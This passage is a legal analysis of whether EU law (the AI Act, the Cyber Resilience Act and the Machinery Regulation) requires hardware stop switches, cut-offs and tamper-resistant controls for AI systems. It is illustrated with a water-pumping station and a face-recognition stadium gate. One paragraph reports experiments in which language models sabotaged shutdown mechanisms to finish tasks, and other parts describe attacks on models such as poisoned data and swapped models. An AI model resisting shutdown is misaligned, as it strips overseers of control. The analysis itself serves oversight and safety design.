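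Article 9(3) limits the provider's duty to risks that it can reasonably reduce through the design of the AI system or by supplying adequate technical information. If the provider sells a complete cabinet with the controller, the drive and the wiring, the cut-off is part of the system's design, and Article 9 would lead the provider to include a relay. If it sells only software, which the water company installs on its own industrial computer, the provider cannot redesign the pump circuit because the circuit belongs to somebody else. Article 9 would then lead only to a warning in the manual not to use the product without an independent cut-off. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a "machine-based system", which does not settle where the system ends.

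Article 8 requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies" when they meet these requirements. Teichmann explains that this means the methods reasonably available to practitioners at the time, so a provider that does clearly less than its competitors risks non-compliance. One of Teichmann's examples is an AI system that balances an electricity grid, for which the state of the art might include redundant fail-safes. If similar systems elsewhere have already dealt with a risk, a provider that ignores it would probably fall short of the requirement.

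That favours the cut-off, since hardwired stops have been ordinary industrial equipment for decades. The pump company could object that a relay is not an "AI-related technology", but this is a weak objection because it would let a provider disregard what engineers know about controlling pumps safely just because an AI model now controls them. A better objection is that "taking into account" the state of the art doesn't require matching it. The words "generally acknowledged" also count against newer hardware. For instance, nobody could invoke Article 8 to demand a guarantee processor while the device exists only in research papers.

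### The "stop" button

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under Article 14(4)(e), those people must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, says this is the only provision in the Act that requires the ability to halt to be built into the system. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

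An oversight measure does not have to be part of the system, however. Article 14(3) lets the provider build the measure into the system where technically feasible, identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The pump company could therefore let the water company install the cut-off, as long as the pump company had specified it before the sale.

The choice is limited because the measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, and a measure for the deployer must be one that a deployer can appropriately carry out. If the company knows that most of its customers run unstaffed stations, it cannot rely on an instruction to switch off the pumps by hand, because no one would be there to do it.

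The clause does not specify a physical button. "A similar procedure" could be an icon on a screen, a typed command or a phone call to someone who can act in time, provided it works. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises the duty as requiring that a human be able to override the system, which is different from requiring that a human be present. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which discusses the same words in a version from shortly before the Act's adoption, also stresses the overseer's power to change the system's output or stop its operation. By that test, the pumping station's screen button is inadequate because it works only while the controller is working properly, and so fails in one of the situations where the operator most needs it.

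The halt must also end in a "safe state", which cutting the power immediately may not achieve. Perez cites the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, which distinguishes an immediate power cut from a controlled stop followed by a power cut. A pumping station needs the controlled stop because water in a long pipe has a lot of momentum, and stopping the pumps abruptly can send a pressure wave along the pipe and burst it. A relay that only cut the power could therefore cause the accident it was meant to prevent, unless the station also had equipment to absorb the surge.

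Stopping the pumps for long is also dangerous, because hospitals and fire crews need water. But the clause requires only the *AI system* to halt. A selector relay could disconnect the AI controller and switch the pumps to a simple regulator that keeps the pressure steady. The water would still flow, and the company would have met both parts of the clause.

Even a working stop button may go unused. Perez describes how a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez also notes that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them. An operator responsible for dozens of pumping stations might not notice a freeze, particularly if the screen still showed the last normal reading.

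An automatic trip, such as a pressure switch that stops the pumps without human help, would be more dependable here than a button, and an engineer would probably choose it first. Article 14's "stop" button clause is the best-known argument for hardware in the Act, but it does not cover an automatic trip because that article concerns what people can do. The trip belongs under the risk reduction of Article 9 or the robustness duty of Article 15.

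Perez mainly criticizes the clause for creating a capability without rules for using it. The clause does not settle who may order a halt, what evidence they need, or who is responsible if the halt comes too late. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority, but a relay cannot settle the remaining questions. If the water company's operator has to wait for a manager's permission, the main may burst even though the cut-off works.

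### Logs and documents

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, such as a freeze at the pumping station. A frozen controller probably cannot log the freeze, and a forced restart may erase its latest entries if they are only in working memory.

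The article does not specify where the system stores its log or require signatures, hardware counters or protection against later editing. The pump company could have the controller send a short "still running" message every few seconds to a control-room server that records when the messages stop. An investigator would then know when the freeze began, without needing the hardware-protected log that some devices have.

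Legislators wrote more detailed logging rules where they wanted them. For remote biometric identification, Article 12(3) lists the minimum contents of the log, including the start and end of each use and the database searched, but it doesn't specify how to store or protect the entries. Article 19 requires providers to keep logs that are under their control for at least six months, and Article 21 lets authorities request them. A company that lost its logs whenever its system crashed would struggle to comply, but ordinary durable storage would solve the problem.

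Elsewhere, the Act requires providers to describe hardware. Article 13(3)(e) requires the instructions for use to state the "computational and hardware resources needed", the system's expected lifetime and its maintenance needs. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation required by Article 11 must describe the hardware on which the system is to run and assess the oversight measures the system needs. If the pump company's controller has no special hardware, the company complies with these provisions by accurately describing the hardware the controller does have.

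Describing the hardware can still have practical effects. Article 26 requires deployers to use a high-risk system in accordance with its instructions. If the instructions list an independent cut-off among the necessary equipment, the water company has to install one, so a provider can create a hardware duty for its customers that is not in the Act. Authorities can also request the documentation for ten years after the sale. An inspector who reads that the only stop command runs through the controller can then ask how to stop the system if the controller fails.

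### Whether a duty to disable implies a duty to build the switch

Under Article 20, a provider with reason to believe that a system it has sold breaches the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". Article 3(16) defines a recall to include "disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have.

A supporter of hardware controls could argue that a duty to disable a system has no effect if the provider has no way to carry it out. On that reading, the pump company would have to build a remote off-switch into every controller it sells.

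This inference is weak. Disabling is only one of four options, and the company can choose another that is appropriate, such as correcting the fault or taking the controllers back. The definition of a recall covers any measure "aiming to achieve" the result, which is broad enough to include telling the water company to switch to manual control. Car makers also have recall duties, and these are not read as requiring a remote immobiliser in every car. The Act also sets out design requirements and providers' duties in separate sections, and when legislators wanted the product to have a halting function, they put it among the design requirements, in Article 14.

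Article 20 does imply that a company needs customer records and a reliable way to send warnings, because it cannot act "immediately" if it does not know who uses its product or how to reach them. In an urgent case, disabling the system at once might be the only appropriate response, but the company could usually do this by revoking a software licence or asking the water company to disconnect the controller. A remote off-switch would also create a new danger, since one mistaken signal could disable the controllers in every town that used them.

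### The argument for a hardware reading, premise by premise

The best case for a hardware duty combines the "stop" button clause with Article 9. Applied to the pumping station, it runs as follows:

1. The Act requires a result, namely that the operator can stop the AI system safely.
2. A stop command that runs through the controller's own software will foreseeably fail when that software freezes.
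3. A hardware cut-off is technically feasible.
4. Therefore the provider must supply a hardware cut-off.

Some of the Act's wording counts against reading it as requiring a result. Oversight must "aim to prevent or minimise" risks, and overseers need the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The clause also refers to the ability to intervene *or* interrupt, so a provider might argue that an operator who can adjust the pumps does not need a stop. These arguments could succeed for a minor hazard, but they are much weaker where a failure could flood streets or cut off a hospital. Proportionality then favours a more reliable stop, and if both functions depend on the frozen controller, the operator cannot adjust the pumps or stop them. The first premise therefore holds for the pumping station, although the stop does not have to be infallible.

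Whether the claim about foreseeable failure holds depends on the product. A freeze is foreseeable in general, but it may do no harm. Perez notes that in many industrial plants, engineers arrange for a loss of power or signal to drive the process towards a safe state. If the pumps slow down whenever the controller stops sending signals, the failed stop command hardly matters. The provider's own tests are the best evidence of the risk. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics set in advance, and a company whose tests produced freezes with the pumps still running could not credibly deny the risk.

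Wider evidence indicates that physical systems often lack a workable stop. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of physical harm mostly lacked the technical capacity for one, while cases of informational and economic harm mostly lacked the legal authority. The 80% figure probably overstates the problem, because a system that somebody stops in time is less likely to cause an incident worth reporting. The contrast between physical and informational harms is more useful and supports the premise.

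Feasibility is the easiest premise to defend for a company that sells the whole cabinet. The danger of a pressure wave makes the cut-off harder to design, but not impossible. The premise is doubtful for a company that sells only software. Someone could add a relay, but Article 9(5) concerns what the provider can achieve through the design of its system, and Article 14(3) lets the provider leave the measure to the deployer.

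The conclusion follows from the three premises only if hardware is the only adequate means, and that assumption is more likely to be false than any of the three. For instance, a second computer might send the stop command straight to the drive, or the drive might slow the pumps on its own.

Evidence about more autonomous AI leads to the same gap. Perez cites experiments from 2025 in which some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Telling them to allow the shutdown did not reliably prevent this. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the AI agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. But Perez observes that an AI model can act only through the conventional software around it, which people can stop by revoking a password or cutting a connection. The experiments therefore support a stop that is independent of the AI, and hardware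 is often a good way to achieve that independence, though not the only one.

Independent software also has weaknesses. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. A provider that relies on a second computer therefore has to show that the same fault or attack would not disable both computers.

### When a physical cut-off is the only adequate means

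The table compares versions of the pumping station that differ in what still works after the AI controller freezes.

| Design of the station | What happens after a freeze | Is a separate physical cut-off the only adequate means? |
|---|---|---|
| The drive locks up along with the controller and ignores commands from any source | The pumps keep running and the main could burst within ten minutes | Yes, if nobody can reach the station in time |
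| Only the controller can send the drive a stop command, but the drive still works | The pumps keep running | No, but the station needs some independent stop, and a relay may be the cheapest |
| A second computer on a separate network can command the drive | The operator stops the pumps through it | No, unless one fault could disable both computers |
| The drive slows the pumps when it loses the controller's signal | The pumps reach a safe speed | No |
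| Staff are on site, a hand switch is within reach and pressure rises over several hours | Staff switch off the pumps | No new device, but the instructions must identify the switch |
| The AI only recommends pump speeds to an operator | The operator ignores the advice | No |

In the first row, the company's tests might show that a failing controller floods the drive with faulty messages until the drive locks up too. A second computer could not help, because its commands would go to the same locked drive, and the drive could not slow the pumps by itself. Someone would have to interrupt the circuit physically, and the operator must be able to do this from the control room because a technician would need forty minutes to get there. The Act would then require a provider that sells the whole cabinet to include a physical cut-off, even though no article mentions a relay. A software-only provider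 would have to specify the cut-off in its instructions, and the water company would have to install it.

If the next version of the product used a drive that could not lock up in this way, a software stop would be adequate again. The Act would then no longer require the cut-off, although it would still be good engineering.

The case in the second row is likely to be more common, and both advocates and opponents of hardware controls could easily misread it. The company must provide a stop that does not depend on the controller. It would break the Act by leaving the station as it is, but an authority could not insist on a relay if the company offered a second computer that worked.

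Such cases will often depend on what the provider can prove. Providers of Annex III systems for critical infrastructure assess their own conformity, so no outside body has to examine the stop before the controller goes on sale. Under Article 16, however, an authority can make a reasoned request that requires the provider to demonstrate that its system complies. The authority can ask how the operator stops the system when the controller has frozen, and the provider then has to produce evidence. The authority does not first have to prove that only a relay would work. A record of tests in which engineers deliberately froze the controller and then brought the pumps to a safe state from the control room would be hard to dispute.

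## High-risk systems: robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. A robust system keeps working safely when something goes wrong, and a secure one withstands attack. The article could cover an automatic trip such as the pumping station's pressure switch. It applies from the same dates as the other design requirements.

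Article 15's cybersecurity requirements are linked to the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware directly, including chips. Article 15 does not name any device, but for a product that strangers can open and tamper with, the two laws together come close to requiring particular hardware.

### Resilience against faults

Paragraph 4 of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. The sensible reading is that a provider must do what it can to reach the level of robustness that suits the product. Paragraph 1 requires only an "appropriate" level, and recital 74, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), ties that level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Taken literally, "as resilient as possible"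 would have no upper limit, like Article 9's wording on technical feasibility.

The same paragraph obliges providers to take "technical and organisational measures", so staff procedures alone are not enough. For example, a company whose only answer to a frozen pump controller was a technician's weekly visit would still need a technical measure, which could be software.

The sentence on redundancy is weaker because it is permissive. Providers "may" achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", and a plan need not be a device. An authority could not fault a provider merely for having no backup circuit if the system was appropriately robust by other means.

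Duplicate hardware also solves only some of the problems that Article 15(4) covers. A second identical computer can take over if the first overheats, but if the AI model misreads a sensor, a copy running on the second computer will misread it in the same way. A backup against that error has to work differently, as a mechanical pressure switch does. For the pumping station, Article 15(4) therefore leads to the same conclusion as Article 9.

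*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises the Act for underspecifying robustness, and doubts that the coming technical standards will be detailed enough to help. Vague wording gives a regulator room to demand more, but it also makes a demand for one specific component hard to defend in court.

### Security against outsiders

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Secure boot, which blocks software the manufacturer has not signed, fits this wording well, as does a chip that protects cryptographic keys from intruders.

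The words "unauthorised third parties" also set the main limit of Article 15(5). A provider that changes its own model is not a third party, and neither is a deployer that changes a setting on equipment it controls. Compute meters, operating licences and location checks exist largely to constrain a chip's owner, so the article does not support them.

Paragraph 1 is a weak basis for requiring such controls against a dishonest deployer. It requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity without mentioning third parties, and EU law defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include protecting people affected by cyber threats, so an advocate might argue that the deployer could count as the threat. But paragraph 5 explains the cybersecurity duty in terms of third parties, and recital 76 likewise refers to "malicious third parties". The Act deals separately with deployers in Article 26, which sets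 out how they must use the system.

Employees are a harder case. A guard who secretly alters an employer's access system has no authority to do so, but is not obviously a "third party". A court would probably treat the guard as one, since the clause aims to stop people from subverting a system against the wishes of those responsible for it. This reading would support controls on who inside the company can change the system, but not controls on the company itself.

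Article 15 only partly covers theft of the model. Paragraph 5 lists attacks specific to AI that providers must address "where appropriate", including "confidentiality attacks" as well as poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model. A provider therefore cannot ignore attempts to extract a model or its data, although the Act has a more direct security duty for the largest general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 15 concerns how a system behaves under interference, not whether someone can steal or copy the underlying model, but this is true only of the first sentence of paragraph 5.

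A system's protection must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Recital 76 adds that providers should take account, as appropriate, of the underlying computing infrastructure, which includes the chips and servers. The same software might need a chip that protects its cryptographic keys if it runs in an unattended street cabinet, but no special hardware if it runs in a guarded server room.

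For AI agents, the safeguard may be software design. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that a cybersecurity standard for systems that use outside tools must address where the system enforces access rights, and it favours limiting those rights outside the generative model. An ordinary access-control program on another server can enforce such limits.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

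The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements". These are hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, including components sold separately. A camera, an operating system and a processor can each qualify. The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer and apply whether or not the product contains AI.

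The regulation excludes medical devices (such as infusion pumps and surgical robots), vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules, certified aviation products, marine equipment and products developed exclusively for defence. The Commission can also limit the regulation's application where another product law gives equal or better protection. As of May 2026 it had not done so, according to Osborne Clarke's *Beyond Software* (2026).

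Manufacturers must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and then meet the essential requirements in Annex I that apply to it. Those most relevant to hardware oblige a product to:

- prevent unauthorised access and report it;
- keep data confidential, for example through state-of-the-art encryption;
- protect data, commands, programs and settings from changes that the user has not authorised;
- keep essential functions available, even after an incident;
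- limit the points at which an attacker could get in, including external interfaces;
- record security-relevant activity, with a way for the user to opt out;
- allow the manufacturer to fix vulnerabilities through security updates.

These requirements all describe results, and recital 8 calls them technology-neutral. A participant in a 2025 webinar asked whether manufacturers must keep encryption keys in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025), published by CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, answers that it depends on the product, its risk category and its use. A TPM, another secure chip, a trusted execution environment or carefully written software could each provide meaningful protection, and some products may need more than one. This answer follows the regulation's wording closely, though the Commission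 did not review it.

Some of the requirements count against hardware that constrains its owner. The integrity requirement prohibits modifications "not authorised by the user", so it protects the user's control of the product. The user can opt out of the security log. Products may process only the data necessary for their intended purpose, which makes it hard to present reporting a chip's location to a regulator as an ordinary cybersecurity feature.

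The duty to allow security updates creates a problem for all hardware controls. A manufacturer can patch a flaw in firmware, but not one in a program etched into read-only memory. This is a reason to keep the fixed part of a security chip small and allow signed updates to the rest. The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter.

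Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, including in older products. Its design requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's requirements for Annex III systems. Products already on the market by then are exempt from the design requirements unless substantially modified. EU product law generally counts each physical unit separately, so this exemption is narrower than the AI Act's, which can cover later units of the same type. A manufacturer that keeps selling an old design in 2028 might avoid Article 15 of the AI Act but would still have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act.

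### When compliance with one law counts for both

The Digital Omnibus added a third paragraph to Article 42 of the AI Act. Under Article 42(3), a high-risk system within the Cyber Resilience Act's scope is "deemed to comply" with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets three conditions in Article 12(1) of that act:

1. The product meets the essential requirements for its design.
2. The manufacturer's processes meet the requirements for handling vulnerabilities.
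3. The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Because of the third condition, a manufacturer cannot rely on Article 42(3) if it secures the product's network connection but ignores attacks on the AI model. Under Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the risk assessment should cover poisoned training data and adversarial attacks. The rule lets the manufacturer do a single assessment and prepare a single set of documents, but the standard of protection stays the same.

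The paragraph did not change the law much, because Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act already contained the rule. According to recital 19 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness, so a gate or pump controller with flawless cybersecurity still has to meet Article 15(4). Medical devices are outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so their makers cannot rely on the rule and must satisfy Article 15 directly.

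The AI Act's procedure normally determines who checks a high-risk system's cybersecurity. But if the system is a product in one of the Cyber Resilience Act's higher-risk classes, and the AI Act would let the provider do its own assessment, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure applies to the cybersecurity part.

### The listed classes, and where AI accelerators fit

The Cyber Resilience Act lists two classes of "important" products and one group of "critical" products. A product's class determines who must check it, but the essential requirements are the same for all products. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes each category in technical terms. For some chips, it uses AVA_VAN levels, which indicate how capable an attacker the device should withstand. These levels come from the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation.

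| Group | Relevant examples | Who checks conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | Most connected products | The manufacturer |
| Important, Class I | Biometric readers; boot managers; processors, microcontrollers and custom chips with security functions | The manufacturer, if it fully applies a recognised standard, common specification or suitable certification scheme; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, Class II | Tamper-resistant processors and microcontrollers designed for AVA_VAN level 2 or 3 | An outside body, unless a suitable certificate replaces its assessment |
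| Critical | Hardware security modules and other devices in a protective enclosure; smartcards; secure elements designed for at least level 4, including TPMs | As for Class II, until the Commission makes certification compulsory |

No category names AI accelerators or GPUs, but two of the Class I descriptions might include them. One covers microprocessors that carry out "central processing functions", which describes a server's main processor better than a GPU that runs tasks sent from the main processor. The other covers application-specific integrated circuits, meaning chips wholly or partly custom-designed for a specific function. A chip built only to run neural networks fits this description, but a GPU fits it less well because it can run many kinds of program.

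Under both descriptions, the chip must also have security functions that aim to protect something beyond the chip itself. Accelerators that encrypt a customer's data and produce attestation reports probably qualify, because they help secure the customer's service. A manufacturer could argue that these functions protect only the work on the chip. AMD expects its processors and reprogrammable chips with security features to fall into Class I, but does not address GPUs separately. On the most defensible reading, a custom AI chip with attestation belongs in Class I, a GPU with the same features may belong there, and an accelerator without security functions is unlisted.

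A product does not fall into a listed class merely because it contains a component from that class. The European Commission gives the example of a smartphone, which contains an operating system and often a password manager but is generally in neither category. A server containing Class I accelerators could therefore be unlisted, although a chip maker that sold the accelerators separately would still have to follow the Class I procedure.

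The proposed guarantee processor, which would sit with an accelerator inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, closely matches the critical category of "hardware devices with security boxes". A company that sold one in the Union would face some of the strictest checks in the regulation, but the regulation would not oblige anyone to build one. The classes may even discourage stronger hardware, because a manufacturer that upgrades a Class I processor to resist tampering at level 2 moves it into Class II and can no longer assess it without an outside assessor.

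### Compulsory and voluntary certification

Under Article 8, the Commission can adopt a delegated act requiring manufacturers of critical products to obtain a European cybersecurity certificate at assurance level "substantial" or higher. It must first assess the effect on the market and consult those affected, and a certification scheme for the product must already exist. Manufacturers would normally have at least six months to prepare.

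The Commission can also add categories to the critical list. To add AI accelerators, it would have to show that essential organisations such as hospitals or energy suppliers depend critically on them, or that security failures in them could seriously disrupt critical supply chains across the Union. Critical dependence will become easier to show as more services rely on AI.

Compulsory certification is the closest the Cyber Resilience Act comes to a hardware mandate. An evaluator would test the accelerator against attackers of a given ability, and a chip whose keys were easy to extract could fail. Manufacturers might therefore have to add protected key storage or tamper resistance before they could sell the chip. But certification would only demonstrate compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements. The Commission could not use it to introduce compute metering or remote shutdown,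 because neither is among those requirements.

Article 42(2) of the AI Act offers a voluntary way to show cybersecurity compliance. A high-risk system certified under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements as far as the certificate covers them, once the certification scheme's reference is published in the Official Journal. The EU already has one scheme, EUCC, which is based on the Common Criteria. It suits security chips well, but a certificate for the chip that holds a system's keys does not show whether someone can fool the AI model with a printed pattern.

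In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act, partly to speed up the development of new certification schemes. The proposal has no legal effect until the Parliament and the Council adopt it, and the Digital Omnibus did not change Article 42(2)'s reference to the 2019 act.

### A face-recognition gate

Suppose a company sells entrance gates to football stadiums. Cameras capture spectators' faces as they walk in, and a computer inside each gate compares them with a database of banned fans. The computer stores both the AI model and the database, so the gate works even when the network is down. Data protection law may restrict such a system, but assume this use is lawful.

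Whether the gate is high-risk depends on how it recognises people. In the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, remote biometric identification means identifying people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance, by comparison with a database. The stadium gate does this, so it falls under Annex III. If a passport gate only checks whether a traveller matches the passport photo, it performs biometric verification, which Annex III's biometrics entry excludes. Article 15 would not apply to the passport gate on that basis, but the Cyber Resilience Act would apply to both gates.

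The stadium gate also appears to belong in Class I of the Cyber Resilience Act, which includes biometric readers and systems that control people's access to physical locations. So even if the AI Act lets the company do its own assessment of the gate, the company can assess the gate's cybersecurity itself only if it fully applies recognised standards or a suitable certification scheme.

Suppose a banned fan's friend opens the gate's maintenance panel and loads an altered model that never recognises the fan. Article 15(5) and the integrity requirement both cover this attack. A program on the gate's drive could check the model's signature, but an intruder who can replace the model can replace the program too. The first check has to be stored where the intruder cannot rewrite it, which in practice means secure boot with a hardware root of trust. For an unattended gate with a locally stored model,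 this may well be the only adequate means.

The company needs secure boot largely because it chose to put the model where strangers can physically reach it. It could avoid the problem by keeping the model in a locked server room and having the gate send it images over an encrypted connection, or by selling the gate only for places where guards watch it day and night.

A thief might instead steal the computer to get the database of faces. The Cyber Resilience Act's confidentiality requirement clearly supports encrypting the database, and Article 15's reference to confidentiality attacks adds some support. But encryption is useless if the key is on the same drive. The gate has to work without a network, and nobody is there to type a password when it restarts after a power cut. The key therefore has to come from a protected chip, such as a TPM, that releases it only to the genuine software.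 If the gate could rely on a network connection, a server could supply the key instead, provided it could reliably recognise a genuine gate.

Some attacks require no access to the computer. For example, a banned fan might wear glasses with a pattern designed to confuse the model. Better training could be enough to defeat this, or the company might need a depth or infrared camera. The company would have to decide based on its test results, since neither law gives sensors priority over software.

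If the computer crashes, a locked gate could trap a crowd, so the safe state is probably an open gate with a steward checking tickets. The obvious technical measure under Article 15(4) is a mechanical release that works without the computer, though a separate electronic controller could also open the gate.

Finally, suppose the stadium itself lowers the matching threshold so the gate stops more people, and switches off the security log. The stadium is the authorised user, so neither Article 15(5) nor the Cyber Resilience Act requires hardware to prevent this. The AI Act addresses it through other duties, such as the Article 26 duty to follow the instructions for use.

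| Hardware protection | Article 15 of the AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act | When the gate needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot with a hardware root of trust | Strong support | Strong support | When strangers can reach the computer that holds the model |
| Protected chip for encryption keys | Some support | Strong support | When the gate must restart alone and without a network |
| Locked or disabled maintenance ports | Strong support | Strong support | In almost every installation |
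| Depth or infrared camera | Support if tests show a weakness | Support through the risk assessment | When software cannot detect disguises reliably |
| Mechanical release | Strong support, as one option | Limited support | When no other independent means can open the gate |
| Log or settings that the stadium cannot change | No support | No support | Never under these provisions |

EU countries cannot add their own cybersecurity requirements as a condition for selling the gate, but buyers can demand more. Article 5 of the EU regulation lets member states set stricter requirements for products they procure or use for specific purposes, if these are necessary and proportionate. A police force could, for example, require a certified security chip in every gate it buys, even where neither law requires one. A private stadium can set any requirements it wants in its contract.

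## EU product laws that already prescribe physical controls

The pumping station and the stadium gate needed particular hardware only where nothing else would work, but some EU product laws require it outright. The Machinery Regulation names devices that manufacturers have to fit, and road transport law requires a sealed recording device, the tachograph, in most heavy trucks and coaches. A company cannot avoid these requirements by showing that something else works as well. EU legislators can therefore make hardware compulsory, but both mandates depend on conditions that AI chips mostly do not meet.

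### Emergency stops and guards

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, covers equipment from woodworking saws to factory robots. It will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP.

Section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III to the EU's Machinery Regulation requires a machine to be "fitted with one or more emergency stop devices". Each device must have controls that are easy to see and reach. It must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and it must work in every operating mode. Once the device has been pressed, the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

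These conditions practically rule out an icon on a touchscreen, especially as the device must also withstand the force with which people may hit it. But the regulation does not prescribe the wiring behind the button. Its list of safety components includes software and logic units that perform safety functions, so the signal may pass through a safety controller that runs its own program. Section 1.2.1 requires that nothing prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command. A robot whose AI model could override the button would break this rule.

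A machine does not need an emergency stop if the device would not reduce the risk. The device might not shorten the stopping time, for example because the ordinary stop control already halts the machine at once, or it might not enable the special measures needed to deal with the danger. Portable hand-held and hand-guided machines, such as drills, are also exempt.

A machine is not exempt from the emergency-stop requirement merely because cutting its power is dangerous. For example, a two-legged warehouse robot could fall on a worker if its motors lost power. The regulation forbids emergency stops that create additional risks and requires them to trigger protective movements where necessary, so the robot might have to crouch before its power goes off. Since it can crouch only while its balance software works, its safest emergency stop may depend partly on software.

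The emergency stop is a backup to other safeguards, some of which are also compulsory devices. Section 1.3.8.1 requires manufacturers to guard gears, belts and other transmission parts with either a fixed guard that comes off only with tools or a movable guard with an interlock that stops the machine when the guard opens. A camera and an AI model that recognises hands would not be a lawful substitute, even if tests showed that they prevented more injuries. For the parts that do the machine's work, such as a saw blade, the regulation generally accepts sensors as well.

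An express requirement also limits what technical standards can allow. A draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety, would permit alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. France objected that this appeared incompatible with the regulation. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), some participants argued for alternatives, but the group broadly agreed that the draft needed improvement and alignment.

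Participants at the same meeting also discussed seat belts. The Commission had intended its original proposal to make belts compulsory in mobile machinery, with no alternatives such as a padded interior, but the adopted text is ambiguous. For now, the Commission advises manufacturers to follow the existing standards, which require belts. A seat belt is therefore the presumed way to comply, but only arguably an express requirement.

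### Control systems and evidence of tampering

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazard. It also requires that hardware faults and errors in the control logic not create hazards. Like Article 15 of the AI Act, these rules require a result and let the manufacturer choose the method.

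Further rules apply to machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with some autonomy. Such a machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its software-based safety systems must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and each record must be kept for a year. A mechanical end stop or a separate controller that cuts the power at the boundary could keep a robot arm within its movement space, though well-tested software might also be enough.

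Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, comes closer to requiring tamper-resistant hardware. It covers hardware components that transmit signals or data and are relevant to accessing safety-critical software, such as the port through which a technician updates a robot's controller. The manufacturer must protect these components adequately, and the machine must collect "evidence of a legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in them and of changes to its software and configuration.

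Section 1.1.9 goes further than the cybersecurity laws because it also covers "legitimate" interventions, including those by the machine's owner. Article 15 of the AI Act concerns unauthorised third parties, and the Cyber Resilience Act protects the user's control of a product. Under section 1.1.9, if a factory reconfigures a robot's speed limit, the robot has to keep evidence of the change. Section 1.2.1 also requires a log of safety software versions covering the five years after each upload. EU law can therefore already require a product to keep evidence of what its owner does to it, at least where people's physical safety depends on the product.

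Manufacturers can choose how to produce the evidence. A seal that breaks, a switch inside the casing or a signed log entry could each be suitable. A draft European standard, EN 50742, will cover these requirements, and in April 2026 the standards bodies were aiming to publish it that October. Many position papers contained requests to delay the rules so that they would start together with the Cyber Resilience Act, but the European Commission did not foresee a delay. Manufacturers that do not fully apply a harmonised standard may need an outside body to assess this part of the machine.

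### How the Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the high-risk regime

The European Union's Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Under Section A, the Act's high-risk requirements would have applied to machinery directly. Now only a few of the Act's provisions, such as the classification rule in Article 6(1), apply to AI systems that are high-risk because of their role in machinery. The design requirements in Articles 8 to 15 do not apply.

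Instead, the Commission must write requirements for high-risk AI into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act. These requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another two. To allow for the extension, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028, and much earlier to give manufacturers time to redesign their products. No draft appears to have been public by December 2026.

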